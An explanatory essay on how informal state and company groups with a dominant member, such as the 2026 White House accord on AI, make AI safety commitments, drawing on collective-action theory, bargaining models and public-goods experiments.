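# Informal groups with a dominant member and the AI safety commitments they make

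## What informal groups with a dominant member are, and how they decide

An informal group is a set of states or companies that act together without a treaty, a voting rule or a permanent organisation with powers of its own. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have made many of their public promises about the safety of advanced AI through such groups. Often one member, usually the United States government or a leading AI company, has far more resources or far better alternatives than the others, so the result depends mainly on that member. Political scientists have studied the same arrangement in trade, finance and arms control, and disagree about what it produces.

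One recent example began at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, where Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives. They talked about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact With Trump* (2026). Zuckerberg then discussed with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, principles that all the large AI companies could accept. He sent other executives a draft before they met President Trump for lunch on 29 September, and Huang helped to gather support. Trump and leaders of six companies signed the resulting one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is now the US government's official term for AI). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed. This account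 relies on unnamed sources. Gold (2026) reported it first, in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, counts three sources behind that report and five behind Politico's. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also worked on the text.

### Informal groups, treaty bodies and alliances

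The academic term for an informal group of governments is "informal intergovernmental organisation". *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines it as an association of three or more states, represented by people senior enough to commit them. Its members have stated shared expectations without a treaty, and they meet repeatedly without a secretariat. The paper counts 149 since 1815, from the Concert of Europe to the G20. Unlike these groups, a treaty body such as the United Nations or the International Atomic Energy Agency has a ratified treaty and a permanent staff who can act on their own initiative.

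Informal groups can be active. The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction. It has no legal status or headquarters, and each state decides case by case whether to take part in an exercise. Even so, Vabulas and Snidal report that its membership grew sevenfold and that it organised significant seizures. They also find that 32% of informal organisations deal with security, compared with 4% of formal ones, and suggest that governments prefer informality where they most want to protect their autonomy and secrets. Both concerns also arise with advanced AI.

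Allies promise to help each other, normally by treaty and against somebody else, while members of an informal group make promises about their own conduct. Those members may well be rivals. China and the United States both supported the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and the companies that signed the September accord sell competing products. Company groups don't fit neatly within Vabulas and Snidal's definition, which has states as the primary members, but the lack of a treaty and of an independent staff matters in much the same way.

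### Where dominance comes from

A member dominates when the others need it more than it needs them. The simplest way to become dominant is to control something the others want, such as chips, models or money. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to partners it had chosen, to help them strengthen their defences against cyberattacks, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Everyone else had to wait. The US government has similar power through its export controls on the advanced chips that American firms design.

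A member can also gain influence by convening the group, because the convener chooses the guests and usually writes the first draft. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the US government signed agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. In August it called companies to the White House to hear about a wider voluntary framework for reviewing new models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details beforehand, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The administration then kept the text private, which left other companies and even US allies guessing about its contents, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

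Finally, a dominant member can punish or exclude others. Trump warned in November 2026 that the federal government would penalise companies that build data centres abroad, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. Exclusion can harm companies even without a threat. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the August framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Some people in the industry fear that customers will drift towards closed models that have government approval.

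The United States has all three sources of dominance. A leading lab has its models and can exclude others by refusing them access, but it seldom convenes alone. In September, Zuckerberg supplied the draft, but Trump hosted the lunch. A summit host controls the guest list and the draft but often little else, which can leave it in a weak position. France and Canada, for example, dominated the structure of the Global Partnership on AI, which 14 states and the European Union launched in 2020, but they did not dominate AI itself. Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists their dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate among the strains on the partnership before it tied itself more closely to the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, in 2024.

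A host that wants a strong country to sign also has to draft the text with that country in mind. South Korea chaired the talks on the OECD's AI recommendation, and the chairman steered them towards a text that the United States could accept. Natorski's only source for this is an anonymous government representative, so the evidence is weak, but the account describes a familiar kind of influence, in which the dominant member gets its way while somebody else drafts the text.

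### From guest list to follow-up

The process starts with invitations, which determine much of the outcome because absent parties cannot object. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were in the briefing room when officials discussed the August framework.

The next step is drafting the text. The Netherlands prepared and negotiated the text for the 2023 summit on military AI in The Hague before the summit began. South Korea, the next host, drafted the 2024 document after consulting governments. Writing the first draft is an advantage because anyone who wants a change has to use time and goodwill to get it. Points that no one else cares much about tend to stay as the drafter wrote them.

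The parties bargain over the remaining points in private. Even some treaties are negotiated partly in private. Natorski notes that when the Council of Europe negotiated its convention on AI, governments excluded observers from the most sensitive stage at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public. Secrecy lets a government concede without embarrassment, but it also makes it hard to find out later who removed what.

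The drafter can then delete any words that someone will not accept, or keep them and loosen the duty. The G7 governments loosened the duty in 2023 in the Hiroshima Process, their principles and code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, by adding that "different jurisdictions may take their unique approaches" to carrying these out. The drafter can also keep the words and go without the objector's signature. The statement from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 kept its references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and the United States and Britain refused to endorse it. Natorski attributes their refusal to that language.

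Each party signs or abstains, and some sign late. A US declaration on the military use of AI had 47 endorsing states in 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024.

Informality hurts follow-up most, because the group has no staff to do it and members have to volunteer. The states behind the US military declaration set up three working groups after a meeting in March 2024. According to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the companies in the September accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole effort. Abbott and Biersteker (2024), in *Soft Pooling*, say that governments deciding together in this way "soft pool" their decisions, creating no legal obligations and delegating authority to nobody.

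### Why equal vetoes are not equal

Many of these groups decide by consensus, which means that a text passes when no member objects. On paper every member has the same veto, but in practice some can maintain theirs for longer than others. *Decision making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) makes this point about the WTO, a treaty body that also decides by consensus and is the best-studied example. Steinberg's *In the shadow of law or power* (2002) adds that governments opened trade rounds by following the rules and closed them by using power that came from outside the rules, and that the United States and the European Community dominated agenda-setting throughout.

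The difference comes from the outside option, which is what a party gets if it stays out or leaves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two members can produce a benefit worth 10 by agreeing. Without an agreement, the larger gets 6 and the smaller gets 1, so agreeing adds 10 − (6 + 1) = 3. If they split that gain evenly, which is the textbook solution for two equally skilled bargainers, the larger ends up with 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 and the smaller with 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. Either member could have blocked the deal, but the smaller cannot get much by threatening to leave, because both know it would then get only 1.

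Stone (2013), in *Informal governance in international organizations*, calls this structural power, and adds that the strong member's exit harms those it leaves behind. It rarely has to leave, because the others write the text with that possibility in mind. But the option to leave also puts the strong member at a disadvantage. It cannot credibly promise to follow a rule that would hurt it badly, because everyone can see that it would do better to leave. Stone argues that formal organisations handle this with a trade. The powerful state gets its way when its interests are intense, and in ordinary times weaker states have more formal control than their size would earn them. An informal group has few formal rights to offer, so its weaker members seem to get little from such a trade.

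When joining a group is voluntary, one member's refusal may not block the text. The September accord went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon, but a White House accord probably would not go ahead if the White House refused to join.

### Terms for judging a promise

A public good is something people enjoy whether or not they helped pay for it. If one AI company finds and fixes a flaw in software everybody uses, its competitors are safer too. They then have a reason to free ride by leaving the searching to others.

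The depth of a promise is how much it changes what a member would have done anyway. Compliance is doing what the promise says. A lab that already spends a month testing each model can promise to spend at least a week and comply without changing anything. A high rate of compliance may therefore only mean that the promise was shallow.

Verification means that others can check whether a member complies without relying on its word. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the August framework doesn't require the government or the companies to publish the results of a review or say whether one took place. The public heard from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company had submitted its Astra model. The September accord provides for outside auditors, but its signatories left open who would choose them and what standards they would apply, according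 to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

### The main AI groups

The main AI groups of this kind since 2023 are these. Who dominates is in several cases a matter of judgement.

| Group | Year | Members | Dominant party | What they promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | 2023 | Seven AI companies at first | US government | To test models before release and share information about risks |
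| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI at first | The founding companies jointly | To share safety research and good practice |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 2023 | The G7; later a wider group of friends | United States; Japan convened | Principles and a code of conduct for developers |
| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | United States; Britain convened | To work together on understanding the risks of advanced AI |
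| Seoul Declaration | 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | United States; South Korea and Britain convened | To cooperate on safe, innovative and inclusive AI |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 2024 | 16 companies at first | Leading labs; South Korea and Britain convened | To publish safety frameworks with limits on severe risk |
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | 2024 | Nine countries and the EU | United States | To cooperate on testing and research |
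| Paris summit statement | 2025 | More than 60 signatories, without the United States and Britain | France convened | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| White House review framework | 2026 | Companies that opt in | US government | To give the government new models up to 30 days before release |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 2026 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, with President Trump | US government; Meta drafted | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee |

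### Three rival views

One view is that a dominant member makes agreement possible because it gains enough from the result to bear much of the burden, and can pay or press the others to join. A second, less hopeful view is that a group that needs everyone's consent agrees only to what its least willing member already accepts. A third is that the dominant member writes the rules to benefit itself, and the others sign because staying out would leave them worse off.

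These views differ on whether there would have been any agreement without the dominant member, and on who gave something up to get it. If the least willing member sets the terms, nobody gives up much, whereas if the dominant member writes the terms to suit itself, the others carry burdens that it escapes. The views also predict different outcomes when the dominant member loses interest. The group might fall apart without a sponsor, or the remaining members might go further than they could before. The second and third views are hard to tell apart when the dominant member is also the least willing one, as the United States arguably was in Paris. A weak text then fits both about equally well, and the best way to distinguish them is to look at whose conduct the text would change.

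## The case that a dominant member makes agreement possible

The most hopeful of the three views comes from the economics of public goods. If every member free rides, the group may end up with no safeguard. A member that gets enough of the benefit can prevent this, because it gains by paying for the safeguard even if nobody else does.

### When one member pays for everyone

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, called a group with such a member "privileged". Let V be the value of the good to the whole group, C its cost, and F the fraction of the value that goes to one member. That member gains by paying the full cost if F × V > C, or equivalently if F > C/V.

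Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safeguard costs 40 and is worth 100 to a group of five. The leader gets 60 of that and the other four get 10 each. The leader's fraction, 0.6, is greater than C/V, 0.4, so the leader buys the safeguard alone and comes out 20 ahead. None of the others would buy it alone, because they would pay 40 to get 10, but all four benefit from it. The group doesn't need an agreement, although it might make one to spread the cost.

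This still leaves the group with less safety than it should want. If an upgrade cost another 40 and added 50 in total benefit, the group would gain 10, but the leader would refuse because it would get only 30 of the 50. The leader also gets 60% of the benefit while paying the whole cost. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, and thought the leader could do little about it. The leader could threaten to withdraw the safeguard unless the others paid, but it would lose 20 by doing so and each of them would lose only 10, so they have little reason to believe the threat.

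This complaint is familiar from military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) concluded that allies would spend too little on common defence and that the larger ones would pay more than their proportional share, and they supported this with data from NATO and the United Nations. Zeckhauser later said their central finding was that the United States was getting about as much help as it should have expected. He added that a large ally's appeals to fairness work better when the sums are small. That is mildly encouraging for AI commitments that require only tests and reports, but less so for any that require a company to delay a profitable model.

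A member's "size" in this theory means how much it benefits from the good, not how rich or powerful it is. The United States has most of the leading AI companies, but it wouldn't necessarily get most of the benefit of preventing an AI disaster, which could hurt people anywhere. It might also have the most to lose from a safeguard that slowed those companies down. So the argument works only if the leader has an unusually large stake in safety, which dominance in chips or models doesn't guarantee.

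### The smallest group that gains

Now suppose the leader gets only 30 of the 100, and seven others get 10 each. Its fraction is below 0.4, so it won't pay alone. The leader and one partner would together get 40, which only covers the cost. With a second partner, they would get 50 and have 10 left to share after covering the cost. If they divided the cost in proportion to their benefits, the leader would pay 24 and gain 6, and each partner would pay 8 and gain 2. The other five would pay nothing and gain 10 each.

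Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used k for the smallest number of members who gain by cooperating even though everyone else free rides. He assumed that members were identical. Ten members who each got 10 from the safeguard would need a coalition of five, since four would only break even. A leader with a stake of 30 reduces k to three. This argument for a dominant member is more modest than Olson's privileged group, because the leader still needs help, but fewer parties have to agree.

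Partners may still leave such a coalition after joining. Each would get 10 outside it instead of 2 inside, provided the others carried on. The fear that the others would stop keeps a partner in, because the remaining two would only break even. If it expects them to continue anyway, it can leave.

How much outsiders matter depends on what the group is trying to provide. Schelling compared whalers who want a lighthouse with whalers who want to conserve whales. The lighthouse only needs enough contributors to cover its cost, and free riders do no harm. But enough unrestrained ships can make conservation pointless for the others, however many join. Some AI safeguards, such as repairing a flaw in widely used software, are like the lighthouse. A promise not to build a dangerous capability is more like whale conservation, because its value depends on who hasn't made it. A US-led group that excludes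 China can therefore provide the first kind of safeguard much more easily than the second. One draft treaty on advanced AI accordingly has the two countries leading together.

Olson pointed out a further difficulty for companies. Firms that restrict their output to raise prices usually need every competitor to join, since even one outsider can expand and take the whole benefit. When the same firms lobby for a tax cut, they welcome any ally. For AI companies, slowing down is like restricting output, while sharing safety research is closer to lobbying, so a dominant company might organise the research quite easily but be unable to organise the slowdown.

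### Kindleberger's stabiliser

In the 1970s the economist Charles Kindleberger applied Olson's idea to the world economy, arguing that "there has to be a stabilizer—one stabilizer". Trade and finance had been unusually open under British dominance in the late nineteenth century and again under American dominance in the mid-twentieth. The claim that such openness depends on one leading state became known as hegemonic stability theory.

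Critics have since attacked hegemonic stability theory's premises about free trade, public goods and privileged groups, as Gowa (1989) recounts in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) call the theory "rather thoroughly discredited" and report that tests on trade gave mixed results. The theory also rested on two prominent cases, which are weak support for a general law.

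*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguished a benevolent version of the theory, in which the leader provides the good, from a coercive one, in which the leader makes the others contribute. Both versions assume that the remaining states can't act together, which Snidal thought was probably false. His models showed that a leader's decline can leave the group better off as a whole, with the benefits shared more fairly. The example above suggests how. The followers of a very strong leader have no reason to organise, because they get the safeguard without contributing. Once the leader's stake falls to 30, some of them must contribute, and members who have learned to provide the safeguard together might go on to provide the upgrade that the strong leader refused to provide.

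Stone and colleagues still think the distribution of power matters, but mainly because it affects what kind of cooperation results. In their model, the leading state moves first, choosing the members of a coalition and how much to ask of them, and the others decide whether to comply. A very large leader picks a few partners and asks a lot of them, while smaller leaders generally gather more partners and ask less of them. The Paris statement of 2025, which more than 60 signatories joined without the United States, looks like the kind with many members and small demands, though one summit isn't enough to test the model. If the model is right, a long list of signatories is poor evidence of strong leadership.

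### A US-led coalition for advanced AI

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, develops an AI version in some detail. The US government, allied democracies and the leading Western companies would pool money and chips to build a very large computing cluster in the United States, and train frontier models on it together. He expected such a cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. He models the plan most closely on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies' financial contributions helped determine how much technology they received and how soon.

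The United States would lead the partnership. Belfield considers consensus, equal votes and votes weighted by contribution, but thinks they all risk deadlock or a vote against the US position. He expects the US government to decide after notifying and consulting the others, who could object or withdraw. In return, they would get access to the models, either through a central service or through copies held by licensed organisations in their own countries. In a later phase, chip makers might sell their best chips only to the partnership.

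These rewards are selective incentives, Olson's term for benefits that go only to those who contribute. They partly answer the complaint about exploitation, because a leader can refuse chips to free riders even though it can't stop them from enjoying a safer world. Excluding outsiders also has drawbacks for the leader, such as lost sales, which it has to consider worth accepting.

The allies would also have something to offer. The Dutch firm ASML makes essential chip-making machines, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, Britain and Canada have many researchers, and several allies have cheap electricity. If the United States tried to exclude them, they could withhold these resources and start their own project. Belfield considers that a distant second best, mostly because the East Asian allies depend on the United States for their defence, but he thinks the possibility gives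 the allies some leverage.

The coalition is supposed to improve safety mainly by being far ahead. With no close competitor, it could take its time over testing. The allies would also want evidence before paying for anything, which would make it harder for one government to make a reckless decision in secret. A joint project would be hard to hide, so rival states would have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and the coalition could reassure them further by showing them edited risk assessments. It might eventually make agreements with them, although he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable.

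The argument about evidence is hard to reconcile with the rule that the United States decides. Allies who are consulted can restrain it only if their leaving would hurt it, and leaving would probably hurt them more. Belfield contrasts his proposal with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but had no part in its decisions and no access to the bomb after the war. He cites it as an example of how secretive a national project can be, but it is also an example of what can happen to junior partners. In his own judgement, the allied project scores above a private or purely national one on five of seven criteria, including safety, but last on feasibility.

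Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a looser arrangement, which he called an "entente", in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, growing quickly and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even its opponents would be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. Amodei wrote of democracies in general, not American command, but the United States would almost certainly dominate such a group because its companies design the chips and build most of the leading models.

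The entente is mainly a plan to keep the peace and protect democracy. It makes AI safer in the technical sense only if the leaders use their advantage to slow down and test, as Belfield also assumes. They might instead use it to get further ahead, and a rival that expects to lose might speed up and take more risks. Both proposals leave these possibilities open.

They also assume that followers will trust the leader, but a supplier's dominance can worry followers as well as attract them. The Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*, a 2026 policy brief, reports that other countries fear the United States could use a "kill switch" on their AI systems to force a diplomatic agreement. This fear has strengthened their interest in "digital sovereignty", or control over their own AI infrastructure. At the time, the brief described a shift by governments to local suppliers as still more of a risk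 than a reality.

### The precedent of CoCom

The closest precedent for these coalitions is CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies set it up in 1949 to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc, and ended it in 1994. It had a small office in Paris but no treaty. Members set lists of restricted goods by unanimous agreement, and each enforced them under its own laws. More recent US-led efforts, such as Pax Silica, which concerns the AI supply chain, are organized similarly.

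In the early years, the United States had a lot to offer Western Europe, which was rebuilding with Marshall Plan aid and relied on American forces for its defence. Congress added a threat in the Battle Act of 1951, which required the government to stop aid to any country that knowingly sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. The law allowed exceptions, and presidents used them instead of cutting off allies they needed. Olson's problem with threats applied here too, because punishing an ally would have damaged the alliance that the controls were meant to protect.

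The allies had more trade with the East to lose, and used their position to shorten the lists. Britain led the campaign for a large reduction in 1954, when the Korean War was over and American aid mattered less. Members had also agreed to restrict exports to China more tightly than exports to the Soviet Union. Britain announced in 1957 that it would stop doing this, and most of the others followed. The United States kept its own embargo on China but could not make its allies keep the tighter restrictions.

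CoCom supports the view that a dominant member can create a group and hold it together for a long time. The early controls are hard to explain without American money and pressure. But the United States could not decide alone how strict the controls would be, and its influence shrank as the other members needed it less. CoCom is also a poor guide to a group that includes both the United States and China, because its members had a common enemy.

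### Unequal groups in the laboratory

Economists have tested parts of this argument on people playing for money. Reuben and Riedl (2007), in *Public Goods Provision and Sanctioning in Privileged Groups*, put 81 people in groups of three for ten rounds. In each round everyone received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. In ordinary groups each token in the pot paid 0.5 to every member, so contributors lost half of each token they put in, while the group as a whole gained. In privileged groups one member got 1.5 per token in the pot, and so made money by contributing everything.

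The privileged groups did better at first. They contributed an average of 26.04 tokens a round out of a possible 60, compared with 12.63 in ordinary groups. Nearly all of the difference came from the favoured member, who gave 17.03. The other two gave 4.50 each, about the same as people in ordinary groups, so the favoured member's example did not lead them to give more. The favoured member even gave a little less than was in its own interest, apparently because the others gave so little.

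In other sessions, members could pay one token to take three away from another member. Contributions rose to 47.19 in ordinary groups but only to 37.08 in privileged ones. This gap could be due to chance, but the evidence is firmer that punishment raised ordinary members' contributions much less when they had a favoured partner. They gave 9.32 tokens each in privileged groups and 15.73 in ordinary ones. Favoured members punished rather indiscriminately, and the people they punished responded weakly. Ordinary members also punished favoured ones early on, seemingly just for being favoured. Reuben and Riedl suggest that a large contribution from someone who profits by it may not look generous, so the others feel no duty to match it. A leading AI company that promotes safety rules could meet the same suspicion.

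In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) put 240 students in groups of six, gave each student €40, and gave each group ten rounds to raise €120. If a group failed, its members had a 50% chance of losing all the money they had left. A computer made the choices in the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from three members and nothing from the other three, who were therefore richer when the players began choosing for themselves. Members of some groups could also announce how much they meant to give, but the announcements weren't binding.

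| Treatment | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Equal, no pledges | 5 of 10 |
| Unequal, no pledges | 2 of 10 |
| Equal, with pledges | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal, with pledges | 6 of 10 |

Inequality seems to have made success harder, and pledges seem to have offset most of that effect. The success rates are rough because each treatment had only ten groups, so the behaviour inside the groups is more informative. In unequal groups that succeeded, the rich gave an average of €3.17 in the first round in which they had a choice, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. Over the whole game, the rich and the poor in successful groups paid about the same. In failing groups, the poor paid €18.17 each and the rich €12.83, and the poor would not make up for what the rich held back.

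These results support a particular kind of leadership, in which the rich contribute early and visibly. Players also kept quite closely to their non-binding pledges, which is encouraging for informal groups, but they could see everyone's contributions after each round. AI companies and governments seldom see each other's actions so clearly. Each unequal group had three rich members, so the experiment is evidence about inequality in general more than about a single dominant member.

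Later work shows that the type of public good matters. Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026), in *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, ran 16 treatments with more than 1,600 people, varying their endowments and how much each person's contributions benefited the group. When benefits rose steadily with contributions, groups did best if the richer member was also the more productive one. When the group had to reach a threshold to get anything, unequal endowments lowered total payoffs, whoever was more productive. Wang and colleagues think that people with unequal endowments disagree about how much each should contribute, and that this does more harm when there is a threshold because the group can reach it in many different ways. Suchon and Théroude (2025) pooled 24 experiments in which benefits rose steadily and found that inequality reduced total contributions and that the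 rich gave a smaller share of their endowments.

Making one member of a group richer doesn't reliably raise the group's total contributions. Giving one member a much larger stake in the result does, as Olson predicted, but mostly because that member contributes more. AI safety probably includes both goods that improve with each contribution and goods that depend on everyone contributing. Each extra test may help a little, whereas securing models against theft may achieve little until every leading company does it.

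### Whether cooperation can outlast the leader

The political scientist Robert Keohane accepted part of the case for a leader. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982) he wrote that large actors have more reason than small ones both to provide collective goods and to organise others to do so. *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that cooperation can nevertheless survive the leader's decline. Governments meet repeatedly, so one that cheats today risks losing the others' cooperation tomorrow. Institutions make it easier to negotiate and to notice who has cheated. A dominant state may be needed to build them, but other states can keep them going because they are useful.

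*Social dilemmas among unequals* gives a precise condition for this kind of cooperation, in a game where n players repeatedly contribute to a common pot. Player i has an endowment eᵢ, and the pot multiplies its contribution by rᵢ before everyone shares the total equally. The number δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the future counts. Full cooperation can last only if, for every player,

(δ/n) × (the sum of rⱼeⱼ over all the other players) ≥ (1 − rᵢ/n) × eᵢ.

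The left side is what player i would lose if the others stopped contributing, and the right side is what it would save by keeping its own money now. With two players and r = 1.6, if each has 24, the condition is 19.2δ ≥ 4.8, so they can cooperate when δ is at least 0.25. If one has 36 and the other 12, the richer player needs 9.6δ ≥ 7.2, or a δ of at least 0.75. If the split is 40 and 8, it needs 6.4δ ≥ 8, which is impossible. The poorer player contributes too little for the threat of withholding it to deter the richer one from cheating.

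This complicates the hopeful view. If a dominant member's own return, rᵢ/n, is greater than 1, the right side is negative and it contributes regardless of what the others do, as in Olson's privileged group. If it has most of the resources but only an ordinary stake, the threat of losing future cooperation deters it from defecting less than it deters any other member. Replacing it with several mid-sized members could then make cooperation easier, much as Snidal argued.

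Keohane's reply has a weakness when applied to AI groups, because he relied on institutions to keep members informed after the leader lost interest, and an informal group has no independent staff to do that. If the United States had done most of the testing and called most of the meetings, the remaining members would have to take over that work before they could tell who was still keeping their promises.

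## The case that such groups agree only on what the least willing member accepts

A leader with a large enough stake in a safeguard may provide it alone, but it can't make the others sign anything. If a group wants every member's signature, the easiest way to win over a member that dislikes part of the draft is to remove that part. By the time everyone is satisfied, the text may require little that the members weren't already doing.

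### Underdal's law

The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 book on fisheries. Under certain conditions, he wrote, "collective action will be limited to those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". Hovi and Sprinz set out the conditions in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*. All the significant parties must agree. They must judge the proposal only on its own merits, which rules out side payments and trades involving other issues. Each party must care only about its own gains and losses.

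Suppose five governments are negotiating how long outsiders should test a new AI model before its release, and the most they would accept is one, two, four, six and eight weeks respectively. If they need a single rule and all five signatures, they will settle on one week, although four would accept two. Groups often need everyone's consent. In a database of environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 79% of the decision rules that members used in practice.

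Underdal acknowledged that arguments, payments and pressure can sometimes move a reluctant party. He later narrowed the law to "pivotal" parties, those the agreement cannot do without. Even a superpower may not be pivotal. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force after the United States had repudiated it.

Hovi and Sprinz add that unanimity protects the status quo, whether strict or lax. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have vetoed the sanctions on Iraq in 1990, but once they were in place, any permanent member that supported them could veto lifting them. Informal groups rarely give supporters of a commitment this protection, because a member that wants to stop complying doesn't need anyone's permission. Underdal's law therefore fits informal groups better than it fits many formal organisations.

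The order of proposals can matter as well. Suppose two members both prefer either a strict rule or a mild one to no rule. If they vote on the strict rule first, the less ambitious member can reject it, knowing that the other will then accept the mild one. If they vote on the mild rule first, the more ambitious member can reject it and get the strict one. This works only if a rejected proposal cannot come back, which is hard to guarantee in private talks without rules of procedure. Still, a convener who wants a strict rule may be able to get it by putting the mild one to a vote first.

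### What high compliance shows

States keep most of the treaties they sign, even though hardly anyone enforces them. In the early 1990s several scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little, and that most violations come from vague wording or a lack of capacity. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that states mostly choose to make treaties that require only modest changes. They compared the scholars' reasoning to that of a school board member who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes at concerts, and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces.

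The argument rests on a model of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100% without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but as the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of complying. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will suspend its own cuts. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods is enough to sustain a cut of 5%. The largest cut the countries can sustain is about 37%, and only if any cheating would end cooperation permanently. Countries unwilling to punish each other will therefore agree to small cuts and make them, so their compliance record will look excellent.

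Downs and colleagues found this pattern in several areas. The SALT II arms treaty reduced launchers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. To reach consensus on a plan to clean up the Mediterranean, governments removed every meaningful restriction on dumping, and pollution got worse. Oil tankers are an example of the opposite. Until 1978, they discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount of oil. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive.

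These examples are selected, and some deep agreements don't fit. The treaties on intermediate-range missiles and on conventional and strategic forces made large cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was collapsing, so nobody can tell what it would have done without the treaties. Every estimate of depth has this problem. Outsiders seldom know what an AI company was planning before it signed, so they can seldom judge whether its promise is deep.

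### Why few parties stay in a demanding agreement

The tariff model starts with countries that have already made an agreement. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) asked how many countries would join one in the first place. He studied agreements that no outside authority can enforce, so each member must find it worthwhile to stay.

Let q be a party's own effort, for example on safety, and Q the total effort of all the parties. Each party's payoff is

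bQ − (c/2)q².

Every party gets the same benefit, b, from each unit of effort, no matter who makes it. Each party bears the cost of its own effort, and each further unit costs more than the last. A party acting alone raises its effort, q, until the cost of the next unit, cq, equals the benefit it gets from that unit, b, which gives q = b/c. A coalition of s members counts the benefit to all of them, sb, so each member's effort is sb/c.

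Now suppose one member leaves. Its own effort falls from sb/c to b/c. The remaining s − 1 members also do less, because they no longer count its benefit, and each reduces its effort by b/c. Total effort therefore falls by 2(s − 1)b/c, which costs the leaver 2(s − 1) in units of b²/c. In the same units, it saves (s² − 1)/2 in costs. Staying pays only if

2(s − 1) ≥ (s² − 1)/2,

which simplifies to s ≤ 3.

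| Size of coalition | Saved by leaving | Lost by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 8 |

The number of parties outside the coalition doesn't appear in the condition, so the limit is three members whether there are ten parties or two hundred. With ten parties and b = c = 1, total effort is 10 if everyone acts alone and 100 if all ten cooperate. A coalition of three raises total effort only to 16. Its members get 11.5 each, while the outsiders, who do less, get 15.5 each.

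This stable coalition is small and fairly demanding, unlike the groups behind most AI declarations. Suppose instead that the group insists on keeping all ten members, who must meet a common standard q, and that each expects the others to keep meeting it even if one member leaves. A leaver would go back to an effort of 1, saving (q² − 1)/2 in costs and losing q − 1 in benefits. The saving is larger whenever q is above 1, so the group holds together only at a standard of 1, the effort each member would have made anyway. If one departure ended the whole agreement, all ten would keep to the best standard, which gives each of them 50 instead of 9.5. But the other nine would badly hurt themselves by ending the agreement, so a member thinking of leaving has little reason to believe they would do it.

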